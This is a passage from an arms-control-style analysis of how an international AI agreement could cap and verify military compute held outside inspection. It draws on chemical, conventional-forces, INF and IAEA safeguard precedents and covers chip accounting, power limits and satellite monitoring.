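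A limit in FLOP per year resembles the Convention's limit on yearly acquisition. It would suit a military that wants plenty of chips for a crisis but leaves most of them idle in peacetime. But the state could stop complying at any time. A state that held 32,000 H100-equivalents and promised to use only a tenth of their capacity would have the same yearly limit as a state running 3,200 constantly. If it broke the promise, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 37 days instead of a year. A yearly limit therefore works only alongside a limit on chips held, just as the Convention limits both what a state acquires and what it holds.

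The remaining option is to use H100-equivalents or a similar unit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule that the government later rescinded, set quotas in one such unit, total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't change its chip's score by choosing a different number format.

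The rule divided countries into tiers. Those in the middle tier, which were neither close allies of the United States nor under an arms embargo, each had a general cap of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Under a separate exception for small orders, a single buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. These quotas applied to American exports. They did not count chips that a country already had or made itself, or limit what a government did with the chips after they arrived.

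Still, the rule shows that officials can write a compute quota in a unit that works for many kinds of chip. An international version would need an agreed list of ratings, including for chips that a state designs in secret for its own military. A state that rated its own chips would have a reason to underrate them, and the most closely guarded chips would be the hardest to test.

### National totals, site limits and shares

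A limit on each site would usefully supplement the national total. It would force a cheating state to spread a training run over several sites, and it would reduce the damage if inspectors misjudged one of them. The Convention goes further by confining most production to one site, but a military would strongly resist putting all its secret compute in one building that an enemy could bomb.

The Convention's limits on vessels suggest another approach, restricting how the chips connect. An excluded site might be limited to eight-chip servers connected only by slow links. Such a site could run existing models for analysts but would struggle to train a large one. It could still run AI researchers, and someone would have to check the cabling. A military might accept a cabling check more readily than an inspection of its programs.

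Under national ceilings, allies could also pool their allowances. Five allies with 3,200 H100-equivalents each would have 16,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 73 days if one of them hosted all the chips. Rules against passing chips on, like the Convention's rules for chemicals, would help prevent this. The CFE treaty also set some limits for groups of states, such as 740 armoured bridge-laying vehicles in active units for each group. An AI agreement could set a similar ceiling for each alliance, although the parties would have to agree on who is allied with whom.

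A ceiling could be a fixed number or a share of national compute. A share has little connection with what the agreement is trying to prevent, though it may seem fair because a country with more data centres presumably has more military uses for them. One percent of China's compute would take about two months to reach 10^26 FLOP, while one percent of the 27 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's American scenario would take four days. A country with 5,000 chips could exclude only 50 at the same percentage. With a share, every new civilian data centre would also enlarge the military's allowance.

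A ceiling set as a share of total compute is also harder to check, because inspectors have to know the total. One percent of the uncertainty about chips smuggled into China is 13,000 H100-equivalents, about four times the allowance of 3,200.

If every member has the same fixed ceiling, a state reveals nothing about its own military by accepting it. Rivals learn that the state is allowed up to 3,200 excluded H100-equivalents, like every other member, but not whether it has 3,000 or 30. A ceiling negotiated separately for each state would give rivals a clue to that state's plans. Whether large powers would accept equal ceilings is a matter for negotiation.

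Negotiators could also combine a fixed cap with a percentage cap. The CFE treaty let states remove weapons from a storage site for maintenance without notice, up to 10 percent of those there or 10 items in each category, whichever was less. A similar rule for compute might allow 1 percent of a state's declared total or 3,200 H100-equivalents, whichever is less. The fixed cap would limit the large powers, and the percentage cap would stop small states from claiming allowances they did not need and might lend to a friendly state.

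The same treaty suggests how to handle a military's demand for extra capacity in a crisis. States could keep additional weapons in fenced storage sites, but had to give 42 days' notice before removing any beyond the maintenance allowance. A military could similarly keep a reserve of switched-off chips under seal, outside the exclusion. Six weeks' warning would be useful to the other side, but a military that needs the chips for a war may not wait that long.

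### Why the ceiling has to change over time

A ceiling on withheld compute would need periodic adjustment because the same amount of compute can do more every year. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ceiling has never needed this, since a tonne of nerve agent is as deadly today as it was when the Convention entered into force.

A ceiling of 3,200 chips would permit much more capability after four years without an update. If chip speed doubles every two years, replacing the old chips would raise the total to 12,800 H100-equivalents. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, those chips could do what about a million H100s could do at the start. Setting the ceiling in H100-equivalents would remove the effect of faster chips but not the fall in compute needed, so the state could still do what about 260,000 H100s could do at the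 start.

*The LLM Mirage* makes a related criticism of fixed hardware limits in export controls. Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American rules. The paper warns that a limit can give false reassurance by looking strict while capability continues to grow. This risk would be especially high at a site excluded from inspection, because nobody outside would see how much its engineers had improved their methods.

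If the ceiling fell fast enough to offset better algorithms, the military would have to hand over or switch off two-thirds of its excluded compute in the first year. A ministry that had just bought that compute would be hard to persuade. Negotiators might settle for halving the ceiling each year, which would leave it at 400 after three years instead of about 120. By then, the military could reach the original level of capability in about three and a half months instead of a year.

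As civilian data centres grow, a fixed allowance becomes a smaller share of national compute, and militaries will argue that it should at least keep pace. Any index will therefore be politically contested, and it matters a great deal what happens if the members cannot agree.

The CFE treaty assigned updates of its lists of weapon types to a Joint Consultative Group, which decided by consensus. The group could make minor technical improvements itself, but larger changes required an amendment ratified by every member. Under a similar rule, adding a new chip to a table of ratings might count as minor, but cutting the ceiling would not. If lowering the ceiling required everyone's agreement, a single state could keep it too high forever. It is safer for the ceiling to fall on a schedule set out in the treaty unless every state agrees to stop it.

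Europe's experience with the CFE limits suggests that ceilings can become outdated even when the weapons they cover change slowly. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a 1996 agreement removed one Ukrainian and several Russian districts from the flank zone, and a later one tried to revise the treaty for a Europe without the Warsaw Pact. In that case politics had changed much more than tanks had, whereas an AI agreement would have to cope with political and technological change at once.

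### Would a ceiling encourage secret work?

One objection to a ceiling is that states treat limits as targets. A ministry that has 500 chips and learns that it may have 3,200 will ask for the other 2,700 and point out that its rival is allowed the same number. A ceiling also makes secret work respectable, because the government can openly build and staff a data centre closed to routine inspection, which would otherwise be suspicious in itself.

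The chemical case gives some reason to doubt the first part. Only 24 of the Convention's 193 members declared Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, so the other 169 apparently make little or no use of the allowance. By July 2023, states had taken 2.9 tonnes from their old weapons stocks for permitted purposes, a tiny part of what they were destroying. But this is weak evidence about compute, because most countries have little use for a tonne of nerve agent, while most militaries would want another thousand accelerators. Negotiators should expect the major powers to fill their allowances, and choose a number that would be safe if they did.

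An AI agreement could also make the ceiling less of an entitlement by requiring each state to declare every year how much excluded compute it needs and for what general kind of work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, similarly, a state that holds less than the ceiling still breaks the rules if it cannot justify the amount. An annual declaration would let finance ministries and parliaments question the figure, but it would do little to restrain a determined military. Inspectors can judge how much nerve agent it takes to test a gas mask, but they have no comparable way to judge whether an intelligence agency needs 2,000 chips or 3,000, especially when it won't tell them what it is looking for.

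The complaint about legitimacy is harder to answer because it is partly true. A permitted site does provide cover. But an open-ended exclusion would provide cover for a site of any size, and a treaty with no exclusion might drive the state away. With a ceiling, other states can at least prove a violation by showing that the site holds too many chips, without knowing anything about the work inside.

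## Accounting for chips that move into military inventories

A ceiling of 3,200 H100-equivalents is useful only if other states can work out how many the military actually has. They can't walk into an excluded site and count, but they can keep an account of what enters and leaves it:

closing excluded stock = opening stock + transfers in + direct purchases − returns − verified retirements

Transfers in are chips that leave the declared civilian stock for the military. Direct purchases go from a manufacturer or importer to the military without ever appearing on the civilian register. Returned chips go back to the declared stock, where inspectors can monitor them again. Verified retirements are chips that inspectors have watched the state destroy.

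| Term | Records | Physical check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | The military's declaration, compared with production and trade data | A one-time count under escort, or a count before the chips enter the site |
| Transfers in | The civilian register and a receipt from the military | Inspectors read serial numbers and seal the crates at the civilian data centre |
| Direct purchases | Manufacturers' production and delivery records | The same check at the factory or port |
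| Returns | A new entry in the civilian register | Inspectors read serial numbers and test the chips on arrival |
| Verified retirements | A list of serial numbers | Inspectors test the chips, then watch their destruction outside the site |

Apart from the opening count, inspectors can do all of this without entering the excluded site. Serial numbers connect the records, so if a cloud company reports sending a chip to the army, the army's receipt should show the same number. Manufacturers' records would be especially useful because so few companies make advanced AI chips, but a state with its own chip factories would have to admit inspectors to those as well.

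A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector closed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Sealing a few thousand crates of chips would therefore be on a scale that inspectors already handle.

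*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a hardware inventory report modelled on the itemised lists of material that nuclear facilities submit. Data centre operators would confidentially list their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low at present because no international body can demand such a list. An AI treaty would presumably create a body with that power, so the low rating is less discouraging than it sounds.

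The equation covers only chips that enter someone's records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats accounting for known data centres and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks. No ledger can rule out hidden data centres, because a state's accounts will still balance if it has a warehouse of chips that nobody ever recorded.

### Why the account needs two columns

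Suppose an excluded site starts the year with 5,000 H100s. During the year it receives 1,200 more, retires 400, and replaces another 1,000, one for one, with chips that are 2.5 times as fast.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chips received | +1,200 | +1,200 |
| Chips retired | −400 | −400 |
| Old chips removed for replacement | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Faster chips installed | +1,000 | +2,500 |
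| Closing stock | 5,800 | 7,300 |

The number of chips rises by 16% and the capacity by 46%. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 5,800 H100-equivalents would need about 202 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and 7,300 would need about 160. An inspector who counted only the chips would overestimate the breakout time by about six weeks.

The account should still include the number of chips, which inspectors can check directly. Nuclear accountants also use two measures, ordinary weight and an IAEA unit called the effective kilogram. For most enriched uranium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% counts as 4 effective kilograms, and the same weight enriched to 90% counts as 81.

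The closing figure in the example also depends on what happened to the 1,400 old chips that left the site. If inspectors did not see them destroyed or returned to the declared stock, the state may still have them, and the safe closing figure is 8,700. Those chips alone could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over eight days. A sensible rule would keep every chip on the military's account, counted at full speed, until inspectors have seen it destroyed or returned. Under a ceiling, the military would then have a reason to present broken chips for removal promptly, because each one would count toward the limit in place of a working chip.

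### How nuclear fuel leaves inspection

Nuclear law has a procedure for removing nuclear material from inspection for a military purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Those states accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The procedure exists for uses such as submarine reactors, which are military but are not weapons.

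The NPT does not prohibit non-explosive military uses of nuclear material (VCDNP, 2023). When a committee of the IAEA's Board worked out what safeguards agreements should contain, it therefore negotiated a procedure for such uses. This procedure became paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard agreement, and appears as Article 14 in many of the agreements signed by individual states.

Under paragraph 14, a state that wants to use safeguarded material in this way must first tell the IAEA and make clear that the use will not break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes. It must also make clear that nobody will make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives from the material while safeguards are off. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep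 the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.

The IAEA's agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting, and does not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity.

If the INFCIRC/153 approach were applied to compute, a state would declare the number and model of the excluded chips but not what they are used for, and would let inspectors resume monitoring when the chips return to civilian use. The chip ledger could use the same entries as INFCIRC/153, whose list of inventory changes includes shipments to non-peaceful activities and receipts from them.

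But paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets no limit on the quantity of nuclear material a state can withdraw from safeguards for military use. The drafters did set a limit elsewhere, capping the plutonium and enriched uranium that a state can have exempted on request at one kilogram in total, with the uranium weighted by enrichment. The lack of a limit is easier to defend for submarine fuel than it would be for chips, because a navy would have to put a submarine out of service to remove its fuel and process it for a weapon, while a military could train a forbidden model just by starting a different program. Paragraph 14 is therefore a good model for reporting transfers, but an AI agreement would have to add a limit on quantity.

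### The negotiations in 2026

No state has yet used a paragraph 14 arrangement, so its reporting rules remain untested. Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In *Agenda item 11* (2026), Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna told the IAEA's Board in June that consultations were continuing, including on the structure of the "material balance area", the zone for which accountants measure everything that enters and leaves. The IAEA had also visited relevant locations and collected environmental samples.

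Three months later there was still no agreed arrangement. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) promised that any arrangement would go to the Board for "appropriate action". This phrase does not specify whether the Board could reject the arrangement or only take note of it.

Brazil, which is designing its own nuclear submarine, has a safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear accounting agency. The agreement provides for "special procedures" instead of a standard paragraph 14 arrangement. Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA are still working on how to apply them, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. In June 2026, the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, noted that the IAEA's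 consultations with states planning naval reactors had continued. The submarine is now 13 years late (Petrov 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*), so Brazil has plenty of time to finish the talks.

South Korea followed in September, formally notifying the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). In November the IAEA issued its first report on the programme, and a South Korean official described the assessment as positive (Jung, *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*, 2026).

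China objects to both the projects and the IAEA's handling of them. Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that China's ambassador told the Board on 18 November that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, and that technical talks between Seoul and the IAEA were not enough. The ambassador also called the project the second case, after AUKUS, in which nuclear material would be transferred for non-peaceful purposes. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements. The AUKUS governments argue that political interference would weaken the IAEA's independence, and that states have a right to discuss safeguards with it in confidence.

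Critics also worry about precedent. InDepthNews argues that whatever terms Australia and Brazil obtain will affect every later state without nuclear weapons that wants naval reactors. Australia has tried to reduce this concern by promising not to enrich uranium or produce nuclear fuel in connection with its naval reactor programme, as EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026) notes.

China has obvious strategic reasons to oppose these submarines, but its procedural complaint has some merit. Every NPT member relies on the safeguards, so the terms on which one state suspends them concern all members. However, if every member could bargain over every arrangement, a rival could block one indefinitely or demand military details in exchange for its agreement. An AI treaty could avoid much of this argument by fixing the reporting form, the unit and the ceiling in its text. The inspectorate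 would then only have to check that each transfer met those terms.

### The army divisions that joined the navy

The CFE treaty's drafters had at least agreed in advance on the allowance for internal security vehicles, but the Soviet Union also tried to create an exclusion they had not agreed on. Around the time it signed the treaty in November 1990, it reassigned three army motor rifle divisions to the navy's coastal defence forces, then claimed that their equipment, along with that of the naval infantry, did not count towards the treaty's limits. The claim covered more than 3,500 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces, although the weapons had not changed and were still on land in Europe.

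The Soviet Union argued that these divisions were exempt because they were now part of the navy, and the mandate for the CFE talks had excluded naval forces. The other signatories answered that Article III counted all equipment in the treaty area of the types limited by the treaty, apart from specific exceptions that did not include coastal defence. The dispute delayed ratification in the United States and other countries for months.

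The two sides settled the dispute in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The Soviet Union could leave the divisions in the navy, but it made a binding commitment to keep its total holdings, including those divisions' equipment, within the treaty's limits, which required matching cuts elsewhere. The armoured vehicles that guarded its strategic missiles stayed outside the limits, but the Soviet Union accepted a cap on their number.

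A transfer should never reduce the number of chips that an AI agreement counts. If a civilian ministry gives 1,000 H100-equivalents to the army, the civilian total should fall by 1,000 and the number counted against the military's ceiling should rise by 1,000 on the same day. If this would put the military over its ceiling, the chips must stay under inspection. The agreement should also count every chip in the country except those it specifically exempts. If it instead listed the organisations whose chips count, a government could avoid the count by setting up a new organisation that was not on the list.

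### Chips that civilians and soldiers share

An army can use chips without owning them by renting time in a commercial data centre. The chips stay in place and remain on the civilian register, so the ledger would show no transfer.

When an army rents computing time from a cloud company, whether that time counts against the ceiling should depend on whether inspectors can still monitor the chips. If they can, the army is an ordinary customer and the rented time need not count. If the contract keeps inspectors away from certain racks, those racks are an excluded site for as long as the contract lasts, and the cloud company should have to report their full capacity as a transfer in before the work begins.

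The agreement should count such rentals by the largest number of chips withheld at any one time, not by the average over the year. An army that rented 10,000 closed-off H100s for 30 days would have an annual average of 822, well below a ceiling of 3,200. But the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that month, and if the army kept renewing the contract, they would reach 10^26 in 117 days rather than the year the ceiling was meant to ensure. Counting the peak would be inconvenient for a military, because it could not rent a large closed cluster for a short emergency unless it already had room under its ceiling.

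The reverse case is a military site that runs civilian jobs, such as weather forecasts or university research. Its owner might ask to count only the share of the chips doing military work. Inspectors would have no way to check that share, and the owner could change it in minutes, so all the chips should count as military. If the military wants some of them excluded from its total, it can move them to a separate hall with its own network and let inspectors in. Chips that cryptographically sign totals of their own use might eventually allow a more flexible rule.

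These rules would be unpopular with cloud companies, which gain from using the same hardware for all their customers. Some would have to reserve racks for classified work and leave them idle between contracts. The cost of this waste would fall on the military and its suppliers, who also benefit from the secrecy that the exclusion provides.

### Chips from before the baseline

An error in the opening stock carries over into every later balance. If a military declares 3,000 chips but has 8,000, inspectors can record every later transfer correctly and still undercount its stock by 5,000. Inspectors also have the least evidence for the opening stock, because none of them were recording serial numbers when the military bought its first chips.

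A state that expects an agreement has time to prepare for it. Before signing the CFE treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. This broke no rule but alarmed the other signatories. In June 1991 the Soviet government made a separate political promise to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of those weapons. An AI agreement that covered a state's whole territory would leave no exempt region within its borders where it could move chips.

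Inspectors could estimate the military's opening stock by taking all the chips that manufacturers had delivered to the country, adding known imports from elsewhere, and subtracting exports, destroyed chips and chips on the civilian register. The result should roughly match the military's declaration. But smuggling makes the estimate so uncertain for some states, including China, that it could not confirm a declaration of 3,200 chips.

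A grace period might produce more complete declarations. For the first year, say, a state could add overlooked chips to its declaration without anyone treating the omission as a violation, provided that the additions counted against its ceiling. Officials who discovered an old cluster in a research institute would have less reason to conceal it. The grace period would have to end, because otherwise a state could wait to be caught and then call its secret stock an oversight.

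Some declared chips will have no usable serial history, because they came through smugglers or from a domestic factory that kept its records secret. Inspectors could attach a tamper-evident tag to each of these chips and test a sample to measure their speed. From then on, they could track the chips like any others. The tags would not reveal how many similar chips the state had left undeclared. An inspectorate should therefore report separately how much of a state's stock it has traced from the factory and how much it knows about only from the state's declaration.

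### When the count does not match the books

Sooner or later, an inspector will count the chips in a building and get the wrong number. Nuclear accountants have a name for this, material unaccounted for. They define it as the book inventory minus the physical inventory:

material unaccounted for = (last physical count + recorded changes since then) − new physical count

Nuclear plants handle powders and liquids, which leave residues in pipes and cannot be weighed perfectly. Recorded and measured inventories therefore rarely match, even when nothing has been diverted, and the IAEA reports the difference together with the measurement's limits of accuracy. Chips can be counted individually, so the difference should normally be zero. A discrepancy would usually mean a clerical mistake, a discarded broken chip, theft or deliberate diversion.

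If a site's records show 5,800 H100s and an inspector finds 5,740, the missing 60 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 195 days but would need more than 50 years to reach 10^26. The seriousness of the gap depends on the training threshold. The IAEA similarly judges a loss by whether it approaches a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg. Negotiators could derive an equivalent figure for chips from the breakout time they want to preserve.

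That figure would have to cover the whole country and accumulate over time. A site that lost 60 chips every year would have lost 600 after ten years. In a country with 2 million H100-equivalents, a 0.1% error in the civilian register would amount to 2,000 H100-equivalents, well over half of a 3,200-chip military allowance. Careful accounting at the excluded sites would therefore achieve little without an accurate civilian register.

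A surplus also deserves attention. If inspectors find 40 more chips than the books show, at least one delivery went unrecorded, and others may have too.

INFCIRC/153 provides a reasonable sequence for handling a discrepancy. The state must report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of nuclear material. The IAEA can ask for clarification, then seek a special inspection if the explanation is inadequate. If the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred, it can act without having to prove that anyone stole or hid the material. It must first give the state a reasonable chance to reassure it.

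An AI agreement could adopt the same standard of proof. Missing chips would still count against the state's ceiling during an investigation. This would prevent a state from making room for more chips by falsely reporting some as lost, though an honest state with poor records would lose a little capacity.

War would make this rule much harder to apply. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the American and Israeli attacks. Iran has not told the IAEA how much survived or where it is. On any new visit, inspectors would first try to check whether the seals were intact and whether anything was missing. A military whose data centre had burned down in an attack could likewise claim that it had lost every chip inside, and inspectors might have to search the wreckage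 before they could remove those chips from the inventory.

Even in peacetime, this method has a gap at excluded sites, where it is most needed. It works by comparing the recorded number of chips with a physical count, but inspectors who are not allowed into a site have only the recorded number. They can establish that 3,000 chips went in through the gate and none came out, but a delivery that avoided the gate would not appear in the records.

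## Watching a closed site from outside

Inspectors who are not allowed to enter a site can still watch its gates, power lines and data cables. If the records show that 3,000 chips went in but the power supply is big enough for 12,000, inspectors would have a reason to doubt the records.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The closest precedent comes from two missile factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. Both missiles left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars, so an American watching a passing train could not tell which one it carried.

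The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh, measure and X-ray any railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. An X-ray image could distinguish an SS-25 from a banned SS-20 because the SS-25's second stage was 20 cm longer. Eight times a year, the Americans could also choose a missile, have its canister opened and look inside.

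Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. According to FAS, they inspected vehicles carrying missile stages or any cargo more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. American escorts stayed with them and confirmed their measurements.

The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, called CargoScan, caused the most trouble. It was still not working a year after the INF Treaty took effect, because Soviet officials had to approve its documents, finish its buildings and then approve the installed equipment. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether it was ready, and a missile left the plant during the dispute, as Lifflander (2015) recalls in The Moscow Times. For the later START treaty on long-range weapons, the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment that inspectors could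 install. An AI agreement would also need such a list, and preferably tested machines, before the first inspectors arrived. Still, portal monitoring under the INF Treaty lasted until 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

Inspectors would need to watch what enters an excluded compute site, because its accelerators come from elsewhere. At a missile plant, inspectors watched what came out because the plant produced the banned item. They would still check chips leaving the compute site, but mainly to give the military credit for returning or destroying them.

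A size rule would be nearly useless. The one at Magna would have let through an upright server rack, which stands about two metres tall and can hold 72 accelerators. One person can carry a single accelerator in a bag. Inspectors would therefore have to check all incoming electronic equipment, however small. An X-ray could show them a circuit board but not how fast it was. They could compare the serial numbers of declared chips with the ledger before the crate went in, and would need to establish only that everything else contained no accelerators.

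Having inspectors watch guards search people would be unworkable at the main gate of a military base, where thousands may come and go every day. It is more plausible at the door of a computer hall. Many secure facilities already ban personal electronics and search bags, so an inspector could watch searches that the host's guards would do anyway. The host would have to accept a fence or wall around the hall, few entrances, and no tunnels or shared basements.

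Even a perfect gate check reveals nothing about chips that were already inside when it began. Inspectors can look for evidence of those chips in the site's electricity supply.

### How many chips a power supply can run

An accelerator without power can't train anything, so the supply limits how many can run at once:

N ≤ P / (overhead × watts per chip)

P is the most power the site can draw, and N is the number of chips. The overhead is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. An overhead of 1.2 means that cooling and electrical losses add 20%.

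Suppose a site has a 20 MW supply, an overhead of 1.2, and H100s that each use 1.4 kW, including a share of the server's processors, memory and fans. The supply can run 20,000 / (1.2 × 1.4), or about 11,900 H100s. If newer chips do twice as much work per watt, the limit doubles to about 23,800 H100-equivalents. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the H100s would need about 98 days to perform 10^26 FLOP and the newer chips about 49.

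On the same assumptions, a military with 3,200 H100s would need about 5.4 MW, so the agreement could limit the hall's supply to that amount. Equipment outside the fence could enforce the limit by cutting the power if the hall drew more.

The calculation gives a true upper limit only if its assumptions favour a cheating host. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each, which would raise the limit for a 20 MW site to 20,000. If the host could avoid all overhead and power only the 700-watt chips, the limit would be about 28,600. A host can also run chips below their rated power, which makes each one slower but often gets more work from each watt. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on a minimum wattage per H100-equivalent and lower it as chips improved, just as they would have to re-index a declared ceiling.

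P must include every source of power. Data centres usually have backup generators, and a base might also have gas turbines, solar panels or a small reactor. If a site has a 5.4 MW grid connection and 20 MW of generators, its limit is 25.4 MW unless inspectors can show that the generators are off. Diesel generators are relatively easy to check over long periods because the inspectors at the gate could count the fuel trucks. At a typical 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating 20 MW would take about 120,000 litres a day, or four large tanker trucks. A gas pipeline would need its own meter. A reactor inside the fence might make the method fail, because it can run for years without a visible delivery.

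The limit still holds when the site runs other equipment, but it is less useful. A base that draws 20 MW might use 14 MW for radar, workshops and heating, leaving enough for about 3,570 H100s. If the host has overstated those other uses by 5 MW, there is enough power for almost 3,000 more. A separate, metered power line for the computer hall would spare inspectors from arguing about how much power a radar needs, though the host would have to pay for the rewiring and prove that no other cable reached the hall.

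Electricity use is a much better guide to how many chips a site can run than to how much they have computed. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggested that inspectors could convert a site's energy use into an approximate number of FLOP, but warned that this coarse measure might catch only large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy an operation uses varies widely with the number format and the data. An operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of a machine's capacity while its total energy use still looked consistent with its declared work. Their most cautious upper limit was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

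Kimpson and colleagues could reduce the limit to about 6%, but only with strong assumptions, including that inspectors could rerun the declared work on their own hardware. A military that wanted an exclusion would be very unlikely to hand over its classified programs to be rerun. The calculation also does not cover a whole site, where an operator could shift work between many machines.

### What satellites and heat images show

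A foreign government can estimate P without permission by photographing the site's cooling equipment. Epoch AI did this with commercial images of a site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of electrical power for computing, excluding overhead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the site's capacity at only 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

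The images show that builders cleared the land in October 2023 and that the first building was structurally complete by February 2025. In June 2025, coloured smears over its cooling fans showed that the blades were turning. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of its cooling towers, and a crane still stood over a second building. Epoch AI no longer mentioned the crane in its description for May, and it counted the second building as operational because the fans were turning and cars stood outside.

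The images did not show the chips, so Epoch AI combined them with a model of cooling equipment, company disclosures, and information about the availability and efficiency of Huawei's chips. For its forecast of later buildings, it also used a reported figure for how full the racks were. A secret military site would not issue press releases. If analysts knew only that the computers used 170 MW, the site might hold 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips, 121,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each, or 243,000 H100-equivalents of chips twice as efficient as the H100. The highest estimate is three times the lowest, and the breakout time would vary by the same factor.

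Satellite images give good warning of new buildings, which at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. They give much less warning of new chips in an old building, because an army could replace its accelerators with faster ones over a few weeks without changing the roof, cooling towers or power supply. Inspectors at the gate would be more useful than a satellite for detecting such a replacement.

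Heat images provide another estimate of power, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, though they note that an operator could conceal the cooling. At a known site, a heat image could check the meter readings. A hall that reported 5 MW but gave off 20 MW of heat would have another power source. The image could not distinguish an accelerator's heat from any other machine's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly treats satellite images as one independent check among several.

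Other states would also have to look for excluded compute that the military had not declared. In its notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, MIRI judges that clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 would probably be fairly easy. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion from the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling plant that looks odd on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. They cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all those below. This analysis is their only evidence for the 10 MW threshold, and intelligence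 agencies can presumably do better. But they think a state could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried hard enough.

An exclusion of 3,200 chips falls in the range where MIRI is unsure whether a site could be detected. A state could declare one site of that size and build a second, with a reasonable chance that satellites would not detect it. Searching electricity records would turn up many innocent sites with large, steady loads, including refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some of which can use up to 500 MW.

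### Recognising training by its current

Different kinds of work load a chip differently, so the current it draws might reveal what it is doing, which a count of chips doesn't. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip ran a language model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards.

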